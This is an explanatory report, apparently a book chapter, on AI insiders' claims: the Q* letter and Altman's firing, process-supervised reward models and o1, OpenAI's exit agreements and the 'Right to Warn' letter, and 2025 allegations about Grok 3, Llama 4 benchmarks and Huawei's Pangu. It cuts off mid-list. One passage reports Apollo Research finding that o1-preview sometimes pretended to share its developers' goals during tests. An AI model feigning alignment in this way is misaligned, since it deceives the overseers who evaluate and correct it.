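The first denial came within hours, when The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* (2023) cited a person familiar with the matter who said that the board never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the firing. Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI 'Breakthrough'* pointed out that this was one source against Reuters' two. A week later, according to AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023), two people familiar with the board's thinking also told The Messenger that no letter had arrived, and added that it was unclear whether anyone had written one.

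The number of sources is weak evidence here, partly because The Verge's source may have been one of The Messenger's two. What each source could have known matters more. People close to the board could say what the board received, but they were less likely to know what researchers had drafted or had shown to a single director. Reuters' sources may have known that a letter existed without knowing whether it arrived, so both accounts could be mostly true.

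According to The Verge, Reuters at first reported that Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had told employees that a letter about Q* "precipitated the board's actions". An OpenAI spokesperson, Lindsey Held Bolton, replied that Murati had told staff what the media reports were about without commenting on whether they were accurate. In the more cautious version carried by RNZ, one source says that an internal message acknowledged both a project called Q* and a letter to the board, and OpenAI's explanation follows. The text of Murati's message would show which account is right, but OpenAI has not released it.

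Bolton denied that Murati had confirmed the story but did not deny the story itself. An OpenAI spokesperson went further, telling Hao that the researchers' concerns had not precipitated the board's actions. Even this does not rule out that researchers had concerns.

When The Verge asked Altman about Q* after his return, he declined to comment on what he called an "unfortunate leak". The Decoder took this as indirect confirmation that the project existed, reasoning that he could easily have dismissed an invented one. That seems right, particularly alongside Hao's sources, but his reply is not evidence about the letter. Futurism reported that he again refused to discuss Q* in a later interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman.

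The board said it fired Altman because he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", a statement that Elon Musk's lawyers quoted and OpenAI (2025) addressed in a court filing. After Altman returned, a new board commissioned a review, which found that the decision did not arise from concern over the pace of AI development, according to Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). The new directors had some interest in that finding because they owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back. But the directors who fired him have not blamed Q* either. Helen Toner, one of them, gave a long public account in May 2024, and Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, used the headline to highlight her statement that the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter.

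That detail makes a staff letter more believable. If a board learns about its company's most important product from social media, employees have good reason to think that it may not know about an unreleased one.

### The testimony in Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company and Altman in February 2024. DailyAI's *Elon Musk sues Sam Altman and OpenAI for pursuing profit* quotes his complaint as alleging that Q* had "an even stronger claim to AGI" than GPT-4. OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as autonomous systems that surpass humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's licence covered only OpenAI's "pre-AGI" technology, so the label had commercial consequences and Musk had a reason to apply it broadly. He had also left five years before the Q* story was published, so his complaint is not independent evidence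 of what Q* could do.

The people involved did, however, answer lawyers' questions under oath before the trial, and the court unsealed parts of these depositions in January 2026. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) lists Sutskever, Murati, Toner and Tasha McCauley, another former director, among the witnesses.

Sutskever's silence would be the most significant, since he reportedly laid the foundations of Q* and also voted to remove Altman. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, covers fewer than 30 pages of a session that ran past page 350. In it, he says the independent directors asked him for a memo about Altman. He wrote a 52-page memo, took most of its screenshots from Murati, and sent it as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. The first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever testified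 that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, much longer than the Q* demonstration had been circulating.

Those pages do not mention Q* or a letter from staff. One section of the memo does concern a "Jakub", evidently Pachocki, one of the men who reportedly built Q*, but it is about a management dispute. When asked what the lie in that episode was, Sutskever answered that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run.

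McCauley's evidence points the same way. In *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*, the version of his article that The Verge published, Heath quotes her agreeing with a lawyer that six matters had contributed to the firing:

- Altman's slowness over adding a safety expert to the board
- his statement that the company's safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4
- his failure to disclose a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without a safety review
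- his failure to tell the board before ChatGPT's release
- a false account of what McCauley had said about Toner's future on the board
- his claim that the legal department thought GPT-4 Turbo needed no safety review

Q* is not among them. The passages that Heath quotes from Toner don't mention it either. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* covers the first two weeks of the trial in spring 2026, and its account of Murati's evidence doesn't mention Q*. It reports that she too described Altman's claim about GPT-4 Turbo.

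The silence about Q* and the letter is fairly strong evidence against the idea that fear of Q* drove the firing, because several people explained their reasons at length and gave others. It is little evidence on whether a letter existed. The depositions are partial, and witnesses answer what lawyers ask. McCauley, for example, was agreeing to a lawyer's list rather than giving her own.

The testimony also suggests how the story could have arisen by mistake. Shortly before the firing, the board received a long, secret document from Sutskever, a senior researcher. He thought he had probably shown it to Murati but didn't definitely remember doing so. Someone who heard secondhand about a researcher's document and an exciting demonstration might have combined them into one story. This is only a guess, and no witness is known to have suggested it. It also fits badly with Reuters' description of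 several authors writing about a danger to humanity.

### Rewarding correct steps

A language model that writes out its working can use each line to produce the next, which makes long calculations possible. But one wrong line usually spoils everything after it. A common remedy is to train a second model, called a reward model, to judge the first model's solutions.

There are two main ways to train the judge. Under outcome supervision, it learns from whether each solution reached the right final answer. This takes little work, since a computer can compare answers, but a solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and a wrong answer doesn't show which of 20 lines was at fault. Under process supervision, people mark every line, so the judge learns where solutions go wrong.

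OpenAI had published a comparison of the two in May 2023, six months before anyone outside had heard of Q*. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Hunter Lightman and colleagues, Sutskever among them, collected about 800,000 human judgements on the individual steps of 75,000 solutions. From these their reward model learned to estimate the probability that each step was correct. The score of a whole solution was the product of these probabilities:

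score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a solution has three steps, which the judge rates at 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2. Its score is about 0.17. Another solution with three steps rated at 0.9 scores about 0.73. The first solution loses because of its one doubtful step, even though its other two steps are rated at least as high as any in the second.

The researchers tested this on 500 problems from MATH, a set of questions from American high-school mathematics competitions. A model based on GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and the judge picked one. Its pick was correct for 78.2% of the problems with process supervision and 72.4% with outcome supervision. Taking the most common answer instead gave 69.6%. The same model wrote the solutions in all three cases, so the gain came entirely from choosing better among them.

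These were much harder questions than grade-school arithmetic. GPT-4 had scored 92% on a standard set of grade-school word problems when OpenAI announced it in March 2023, so the ability Reuters described, taken literally, was already available to paying customers. But OpenAI had included some of that set's practice questions in GPT-4's training. The researchers may have been excited by a model that could solve such problems without having seen similar ones, or by a small model whose accuracy kept rising with more computing power. Either would have been more interesting than its score suggested. This is a guess, because OpenAI has not published the demonstration.

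The judge in Lightman and colleagues' work only chose among finished solutions and did not change the model that wrote them. Its scores could also be used for reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a problem many times and a computer adjusts its weights to make the highest-scoring lines of reasoning more likely. Lightman and colleagues called this a natural next step and deliberately left it out.

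Q* may have been that step, or something near it. The name encouraged such guesses, since Q* is textbook notation in reinforcement learning for the value of an action when every later choice is the best possible. The Decoder listed several outsiders' theories, including process-supervised reward models, methods for searching through branching lines of reasoning, and giving a model more time to answer. The last theory has some support in The Information's report that Sutskever had started a project called GPT-Zero in 2021 to give a language model more time and computing power for each answer.

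### From Q* to Strawberry to o1

The next report of Q* came in July 2024, when Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) relayed a Reuters story about Strawberry, a project meant to produce AI that could plan ahead and work through multi-step problems. It identified Strawberry as the current version of Q*. The week before, OpenAI's leaders had told staff that their systems were "on the cusp" of human-like problem-solving, the second of five levels on the company's own scale.

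On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of a model called o1. The link from Strawberry to o1 is firm, because Noam Brown, one of the researchers, used a strawberry symbol as the model's other name when he announced it. The link from Q* to Strawberry rests on Reuters' sources, but OpenAI's published credits for o1 support it. They list Pachocki and Sidor among the project's leaders, and Sutskever and Lightman among its foundational contributors. These are largely the people whom The Information had connected with Q* or who wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step*.

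*Learning to Reason with LLMs*, OpenAI's announcement of o1, explained that the company had used reinforcement learning to train the model to work through a long chain of thought before answering. Results improved with more of this training and when the model spent longer on each question. OpenAI reported scores on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a 15-question exam for strong high-school students. GPT-4o, its best general model until then, solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. The preview released to customers that day solved about 45%, and the full model followed in December.

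The scores are only of historical interest now, but the jump was very large for a single generation and shows that there was an advance. If the reported link holds, the researchers whom Reuters' source described as very optimistic about Q*'s future had good reason to be. The preview came about ten months after the Reuters story.

It is less clear whether rewarding individual steps made the difference. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users and did not disclose whether it had rewarded correct steps, correct answers or both. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained R1, a model with similar scores in mathematics, mostly by rewarding correct final answers, and that its attempts to reward individual steps had not worked well. *Let's Verify Step by Step* was part of the research that led to o1, but an outsider who read it in 2023 could not have known which part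 of the method would prove essential.

### Did it threaten humanity?

The case for alarm started from the idea that solving unfamiliar mathematics problems suggests some ability to reason, because a sum has only one right answer, whereas a language model can write an acceptable email in many ways. RNZ's copy of the Reuters story adds that researchers thought such an ability could extend to original science. It also mentions a team at OpenAI, formed from two groups working on code and mathematics, that was trying to improve models' reasoning so that they could eventually do scientific work. Hetzner's 2023 article extends the argument to AGI, and then to an AGI that regards people as a threat. Success at grade-school mathematics is evidence of an ability to reason, but it is hardly any evidence that an AGI would regard people as a threat.

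People close to the work seem not to have shared the fear. Hao's two sources doubted that Q* was a breakthrough that should cause existential dread. The letter supposedly helped lead to Altman's firing, but Pachocki and Sidor, the two men credited with building Q*, resigned when the board fired him and came back when he did. They may have been worried about the technology and still trusted him more than the board. Altman said in early November 2023 that reaching AGI would take "another breakthrough" beyond current language models. The demonstration was probably already circulating by then, which suggests that he did not think Q* was enough, unless he was being discreet.

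OpenAI's safety assessment of o1-preview is the closest thing to a later check on the letter's reported warning. The company rated the model's overall risk as medium, on a scale from low to critical. It found that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and rated the risks from hacking and autonomous action as low. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that o1-preview sometimes pretended to share its developers' goals during tests, though Apollo did not think it capable of catastrophic scheming. These hazards are real and partly new, but they fall far short of a threat to humanity, and Q* in November 2023 was presumably weaker than o1-preview.

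A defender of the letter could reply that its authors were warning about where the technique would lead rather than about a program that did simple math. If so, the release of o1 neither confirms nor refutes their warning. It does show that they, or whoever briefed Reuters, had noticed something important early. Judging the warning would require knowing how they expected the harm to come about and how soon, which the sources left out. Tests can establish little even about a finished model. In a deposition that the court played at the trial, Toner compared building AI models to alchemy, with no clear-cut way to test whether the result is safe, according to Elizabeth Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge.

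## The "Right to Warn" letter and OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies knew things about their systems that the public did not, and that contracts stopped employees from talking about them. The letter is public and seven signatories gave their names, so its existence is not in doubt, unlike that of the Q* letter of the year before. But it doesn't name any unreleased model or hidden ability, partly because of the contracts, which had become public knowledge only the month before.

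### What departing staff had to sign

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that vests in stages as they work. Once equity has vested, the employee normally keeps it. In May 2024 the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper wrote, in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

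The ban on mentioning the agreement also meant that when a safety researcher left without comment, outsiders had no idea that a contract might be the reason for the silence.

OpenAI's exit agreements became known largely through Daniel Kokotajlo, who had spent two years on the company's governance and safety teams, working mainly on forecasts. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case history by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, he resigned in April 2024 and wrote on the online forum LessWrong on 11 May that he had refused to sign. He said the equity he had given up made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets put it at $1.7 million to $2 million. He wanted to remain able to criticise the company but wasn't sure yet what he would want to say, so he seems to have given up the equity to be free to speak in general rather than to reveal a particular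 secret.

Vox published its first story on 17 May. Altman responded to it the next day in a post that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in any document, and that he had not known about it.

Vox then obtained company papers that cast doubt on the last part. Altman and other senior executives had signed documents that put former employees' equity at risk, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. Vox's second story described two cases in which departing employees had seven days to decide whether to accept the terms. Altman's signature shows that he approved the documents, but he may not have read every clause. The following year, 12 former staff asked to be heard in Musk's lawsuit against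 OpenAI, Fortune (2025) reported. In a court declaration, former employee Todor Markov accused Altman of lying about what he knew, which has not been proven.

OpenAI withdrew most of the terms within days. It told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. If that is accurate, Kokotajlo kept his stake too, though he had no reason to expect this when he refused to sign. The company promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release people from existing ones, except where the clause was mutual. AIWI counts five people who have said publicly that OpenAI released them, and cites an estimate that more than 500 may have signed. Anthropic, which had used similar terms in its severance agreements, said in July that it was removing them too.

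None of this affected the confidentiality agreements that staff sign when they join, and Kokotajlo pointed out that he was still bound by one. For claims about capabilities, these agreements matter more than the exit agreements because they cover information such as the next model's test results. After May 2024, former staff were mostly free to share their opinions but still could not safely disclose the facts behind them.

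### The letter's claim and its four requests

Eleven of the 13 signatories came from OpenAI. Four still worked there and signed anonymously, as did two former employees. The other five, Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, were former employees who signed by name. The remaining two signatories came from Google DeepMind. Ramana Kumar had left, while Neel Nanda was the only person to sign by name while still employed at either company. Nanda now leads a research team at Google DeepMind, so signing does not seem to have ended his career there. The well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the group without charge.

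The central claim is that the companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can and cannot do, how well their protective measures work and how likely various harms are. According to the signatories, the companies had only weak duties to share some of this with governments and no duty to share it with anyone else. They added that ordinary whistleblower law, with its focus on illegal acts, was little help. They asked companies to commit to four things:

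- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no retaliation through a critic's equity
- an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation
- a culture in which staff can also raise concerns in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

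The last request is the boldest, but the signatories accept that once a proper anonymous channel exists, people should use it first. In effect, they were asking for permission to disclose information later if they needed to, and they disclosed nothing in the meantime.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest" AI systems and agreed that debate was crucial. It also pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened that spring. It did not deny holding information that the public lacked, though any company would have found that difficult to deny. Google declined to comment, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*.

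### Why the letter names no hidden ability

The letter's lack of detail drew immediate criticism. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) warned that readers hoping for startling allegations would be disappointed, and complained that such letters rarely connect general fears to companies' decisions. It also offered the obvious explanation that the signatories' contracts forbade them to say more.

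That explanation is reasonable. Four signatories still had jobs to lose, and everyone who had left was presumably still under a confidentiality agreement like Kokotajlo's. But the explanation would apply equally well if there had been nothing remarkable to reveal, so the silence isn't evidence of a secret. Not all of the named signatories were well placed to know one, either. Ziegler had left OpenAI in 2021, before ChatGPT, and Saunders had left in February 2024. The four anonymous employees were the most likely to have seen the newest models, but if the joint letter had included something only one of them had seen, it would have helped the company identify the source.

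The letter can also be read more simply, since information about capabilities may concern a product already on sale rather than a secret model. A company may know how often that product helps with dangerous requests, or how little time its testers had, and not disclose it. In the terms used earlier, the letter alleges a disclosure gap and makes no claim about the size of the capability gap.

That summer's disclosures fit this reading. In July The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety team had rushed its tests of GPT-4o to meet a self-imposed launch date in May. Grassley (2024), a letter from the Republican senator Chuck Grassley to Altman, recounts that several employees described the process as "squeezed" and that the episode had led some of them to speak out. GPT-4o was already public by then, but how OpenAI had tested it had not been disclosed.

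Kokotajlo did make one specific complaint in the New York Times article that appeared alongside the letter, saying some employees believed that Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it, but the denial turned out to be wrong. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), which summarises a New Yorker investigation, Microsoft has since confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India. The test took place in 2022, before the model's release, against OpenAI's advice and without clearance from the safety board the two companies shared. Tasha McCauley later listed this test among the reasons for dismissing Altman. Hilton, another signatory, said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored".

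This is the best-supported disclosure connected with the letter, and it counts as whistleblowing on almost any definition, because two companies had set up a safety check and one of them bypassed it. The concealment was unusual because members of the public were already using the unreleased model without knowing it.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

One or more anonymous whistleblowers from OpenAI reported the contracts to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. An SEC rule forbids companies from hindering people who want to report possible violations to the agency, and the SEC pays rewards for reports that lead to successful cases. The whistleblowers' lawyers wrote to the SEC's chairman on 1 July 2024 urging an investigation, and the letter reached the press on 13 July.

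KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), the law firm's own summary, lists four alleged violations. OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and staff had to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, keep the agreements secret, and give up the rewards Congress had created to encourage reporting. The lawyers wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure clause, make the company tell past and present staff about their rights, and fine it for each improper agreement.

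OpenAI told The Washington Post that its policy protected employees' right to make such reports and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. Removing them would not necessarily have spared OpenAI a penalty. In the letter to the chairman, the lawyers cited the SEC's first case of this kind, in which the agency penalised the engineering company KBR even though KBR agreed to change its wording.

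The complaint relies on documents and an existing rule, so the SEC could have decided it without judging how powerful or dangerous OpenAI's models were. But the lawyer Stephen Kohn said in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (2024) that it also asked for an investigation of any underlying misconduct that employees had been too intimidated to disclose. The whistleblowers' identities and the details of the complaint remain confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it makes any claims about the models.

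No outcome of the SEC complaint has become public. The Post reported that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the paper could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. AIWI's history, which runs into 2026, lists no announced action. Five senators wrote to Altman that July. In August Grassley asked him how many SEC investigations OpenAI had faced since the start of 2023, and how many employees had asked the company's permission to talk to federal authorities. If OpenAI has supplied the second number, it would help show how the contracts worked in practice.

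### What Saunders told the Senate

On 17 September 2024, William Saunders testified to a Senate subcommittee at a hearing on insiders' views of AI. He had worked at OpenAI for three years, most recently on its Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. In his *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he told senators it was plausible that someone could build AGI in as little as three years.

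His evidence about capability came from o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI had announced five days earlier. He said it had gone from failing to qualify for an international programming contest for school pupils to winning a gold medal, a better result than he had managed after years of training. OpenAI reported the gold-medal score only for a run in which the model could submit 10,000 answers to each problem, while contestants get 50. He added that o1 was the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. OpenAI had published both findings and Saunders had left in February, so on this point he gave the senators an expert's reading of public results.

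The new information in his testimony was about security. He said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's systems would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass the access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. This was a first-hand account of a failing in something the company controlled, and OpenAI's records could confirm or refute it. He also said that OpenAI had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour, and that the Superalignment team had broken up after its leaders struggled to get the resources they needed.

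Helen Toner, who had been on the board that fired Altman, testified at the same hearing. *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024) concentrated on subjects where she saw a gap between how people inside the leading companies talk and how the public does, above all the prospect of AGI. Insiders can expect AGI soon because they trust a trend that everyone can see, even if they have no secret model that proves it.

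### Why OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of the Superalignment team, in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information, citing one person with knowledge of the matter, that the company had fired him and Pavel Izmailov, a researcher who worked on reasoning, for allegedly leaking information. It was unclear what either man had allegedly leaked.

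Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises the account Aschenbrenner gave in a podcast interview on 4 June, the day the open letter appeared. He had written an internal memo on OpenAI's security, which he thought inadequate, and human resources gave him a formal warning after he shared it with the board. He said the company told him that the memo was why it fired him rather than warning him again. A lawyer had also questioned him about his views on AI progress and his team's loyalty.

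According to NDTV, he said the leak was a brainstorming document on the safety and security measures needed on the way to AGI, which he had shown to three outside researchers for comment. He denied that it contained anything sensitive. He said the passage OpenAI objected to was about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, and that the company's public plans already assumed something similar.

OpenAI later told the New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised did not lead to his departure. He admits that he sent a company document to outsiders, and OpenAI does not dispute that he complained to the board about security. They disagree about which of these led to his dismissal. The only detailed account is his, and the dismissal papers that might settle the question are not public. Saunders's testimony that models could be stolen makes the security complaint itself more believable.

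Also on 4 June, Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page paper that sets out a path from GPT-4 to AI far beyond human ability. It is probably the best-known forecast by anyone who has left OpenAI. He writes that he drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip", though readers could easily take the paper for inside knowledge. Outsiders could learn little from it about what OpenAI had in its laboratory in the spring of 2024. He evidently believed his forecast, and he later turned the paper into the investment thesis of a hedge fund (Fortune, 2025).

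### "Not that far ahead"

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had seen far more of the company than any of the letter's named signatories. In June 2024 she told Fortune that OpenAI had capable models in its labs, but that they were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free. She seems to have said this on stage at a dinner in San Francisco on 11 June, a week after the letter. *OpenAI’s Mira Murati fires back at Elon Musk* (Kopytoff, 2024) reports that she said at the dinner that OpenAI was trying to be as transparent as possible.

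Three months later, on 12 September, OpenAI released o1-preview, which was far better at competition mathematics than GPT-4o, the company's best public model in June. So on problems of this kind, the models OpenAI was developing that summer were a long way ahead of GPT-4o.

Whether Murati's statement was wrong depends partly on how well o1 worked in June. OpenAI was working on Q*, o1's reported ancestor, by the previous autumn. The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO dampens expectations of radically improved AI models* noted at the time that refining and safety-testing a model often takes several months. On that timeline, OpenAI would have had a working version of o1 in the lab by early summer. The hurried tests of GPT-4o are a reason not to rely too heavily on that estimate. OpenAI has not published o1's June scores, which could have been much lower than its September scores because the model improved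 with further training.

She was probably telling the truth as she saw it. OpenAI had only recently announced that it was training its next frontier model, so it probably had no finished successor to GPT-4 to hide. If she was thinking of general-purpose models, the ones in the lab may well have been close to GPT-4o. Even in September, human raters did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o for some writing tasks. The longer version of her remark, which Willison also posted, also supports this. In it, she contrasted AI with earlier technologies because people could get used to its abilities and risks as it developed, and a lag of three months is very short by that standard.

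So she was roughly right about the release lag, and perhaps about general-purpose models, but her words gave a poor idea of the capability gap in mathematics and programming. She didn't hint at anything spectacular, although as an executive with a product to sell she had at least as much reason to do that as to make outsiders feel included.

Murati's listeners made a larger mistake than she did by treating her description of the models that existed in June as a forecast. The Decoder concluded that no major leap in performance was imminent, and Gary Marcus, who had earlier dismissed the claims about LaMDA, took her statement as confirmation that progress had plateaued. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, promised major advances before the end of the year, and he was right. An experimental method that was still improving could make Murati's description out of date by September.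 On 25 September, less than two weeks after o1-preview came out, she announced that she was leaving OpenAI, as Brice (2024) reported in *OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati is stepping down*.

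## Insiders who said a model was weaker than claimed: xAI, Meta and Huawei, 2025

Murati had played down the models in OpenAI's labs. In 2025, people who worked at xAI, Meta and Huawei, or said they did, told the public that a model was worse or less original than its maker wanted people to think. Such claims are easier to check than claims that a company is understating its models, because a company that exaggerates is usually promoting a model it has released or soon will, which anyone can test once it is out. If the company also publishes the weights, as Meta and Huawei did, outsiders can look for signs of where the model came from.

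### De Kraker's ranking of Grok 3

Benjamin De Kraker was an engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok. Early in 2025, before xAI released Grok 3, he posted on X his ranking of AI models for writing code. According to TechIssuesToday, he put OpenAI's o1-pro, o1 and o3-mini above Grok 3, but he called the list his opinion and wrote "(expected, tbd)" beside Grok 3. He gave no test result, and the ranking appears to have been a guess about how Grok 3 would do.

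De Kraker said xAI told him to delete the post or lose his job. He resigned instead. Futurism's *Poster's Paradise* reports that xAI objected to his mentioning the unreleased model and treated even the words "Grok 3 – TBD" as confidential. Musk had announced the model on the same site more than a month earlier, so its existence was not a secret. xAI could have argued more convincingly that readers assume an xAI engineer has used the model, so a low ranking from him seems to reveal internal results even when he marks it as provisional.

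xAI released Grok 3 in the week before 24 February, as Fortune (2025) reported. From then on, anyone could give it and the OpenAI models the same programming tasks, and De Kraker's opinion no longer mattered much. He had not accused xAI of any wrongdoing, so he was not a whistleblower by Near and Miceli's definition. The episode is better evidence of how little xAI would tolerate from its staff, since it was prepared to lose an engineer over a guess that its customers could soon check for themselves.

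### Llama 4 and the test questions

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025. Both have a "mixture of experts" design, in which parts of the network are split into many sections and the model uses only a few of them for each piece of text. Maverick has 400 billion weights but uses 17 billion at a time.

Almost immediately, someone who claimed to have worked on Llama 4 posted an accusation on 1Point3Acres, a forum popular with Chinese people in North America. According to the translation in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*, the internal model remained far behind the best open models after repeated training, and company leaders then suggested mixing the test sets of various benchmarks into post-training to produce a result that "looks okay". The poster wrote that they had submitted their resignation and asked Meta to leave their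 name off the technical report.

Publishing scores from a model deliberately trained on the test questions would deceive customers, and possibly investors, so this accusation would count as whistleblowing if its author was who they claimed to be.

The accusation became stronger as others repeated it. In Neowin's translation of the post, the author claims first-hand knowledge that leaders "suggested" using the test sets, but had only "heard" that Meta's vice president of AI resigned for the same reason. Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* reports that the leaders allegedly mixed in the test sets, and that the author claims a direct link between the practice and the departure of Joelle Pineau, Meta's head of AI research.

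Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice president of generative AI, called the claim that Meta had trained on test sets "simply not true", as quoted in ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*. His denial leaves open whether anyone suggested doing so. Users had been complaining that the models performed worse than Meta's scores implied, and VentureBeat reported that Meta attributed this to bugs caused by the fast rollout.

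These explanations lead to different predictions. If faulty software was to blame, Llama 4 should have improved on all kinds of questions once the companies hosting it fixed the bugs. If Llama 4 had memorised test questions, it should do much better on published questions than on new ones of the same difficulty, however well the software works. Beebom found that Maverick fell short of Meta's claims, particularly in coding. Either explanation could account for that, and the accusation about test sets remains unproven.

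Outsiders did establish that Maverick's high place on LM Arena, a public ranking, belonged to a version people could not download. LM Arena ranks models by having people compare answers from two of them and vote for the better one. Maverick entered in second place, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Meta had submitted "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version tuned for conversation. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the ranking's rules did not specifically forbid this and that Meta gave the model its correct name, but did not explain that the result did not apply to the public version. Simon Willison, who had been impressed by the ranking, told The Verge that he was kicking himself for not reading the small print.

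The special version that Meta kept back was better at winning votes, but it was not simply a stronger model. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted by VentureBeat, found it juvenile and full of emojis, while he thought the public model was "quite smart" and had a reasonable tone.

This gives the anonymous author only a little support, because LM Arena has no answer key to memorise, so entering a special version is different from training on test questions. It does show that Meta was willing to advertise a score that its public model had not achieved. Meta also said that Behemoth, a still larger Llama 4 model, outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4.5, but it never released Behemoth, so outsiders could not check that claim.

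### Huawei and the origin of Pangu

On 30 June 2025 Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab said it had trained the model from scratch on Ascend chips, the company's alternative to Nvidia's. If the lab had started from somebody else's weights, the same test scores would be much weaker evidence of what Huawei and its chips could do.

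Four days later a group calling itself HonestAGI posted an analysis on the code-sharing site GitHub. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) argued that Huawei had derived Pangu Pro MoE from Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, by "upcycling". Upcycling means copying an ordinary model's weights into a mixture-of-experts model and then training the result further.

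Noah's Ark Lab denied this the next day. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes its statement that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". Bloomberg Law's *Huawei’s AI Lab Fends Off Accusations It Copied Rival Models* (2025) calls the public rebuttal unusual for a secretive laboratory. Huawei acknowledged using open-source code, which it called common practice, and said it had followed the licence terms.

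By 6 July a wider accusation was circulating, apparently from inside the laboratory. In *盘古之殇* (roughly, "The Sorrow of Pangu"), the anonymous hw-whistleblower (2025) claimed to work on the Pangu team, although ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025) attributes the accusation to a former employee. According to dworks's English summary, *Huawei Accused of Cloning and Renaming Qwen and DeepSeek Models*, hw-whistleblower alleged that another team at Huawei had renamed Qwen and DeepSeek models and presented them as its own.

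To prove their identity, the author named the laboratory's managers, explained its military-style unit names, and described working Saturdays in Suzhou, where the afternoon tea once included crayfish. They also described failed projects. An early Pangu model split text so inefficiently that every digit, space and Chinese character took up a separate unit, and replacing that system took further training on at least a trillion units of text. A later model with 230 billion weights failed in training. These details make it likely that the author knew the laboratory well, but someone could know all this without having seen anyone copy a model. The details also suggest a motive for copying, since the team was under pressure and falling behind Alibaba.

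### How to compare two models' fingerprints

The HonestAGI analysis needed no inside information, because both companies had published their models' weights. Each layer of a Transformer contains an attention mechanism, which lets the model draw on other words in the text as it processes each one. This mechanism relies mainly on four grids of weights, called the query, key, value and output matrices. Yoon and colleagues compared these matrices across the two companies' models.

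1. For each layer, they calculated the standard deviation of all the weights in the query matrix, which measures how widely the weights are spread around their average. This gave one number per layer, and so a curve running from the first layer to the last. They did the same for the other three matrices.
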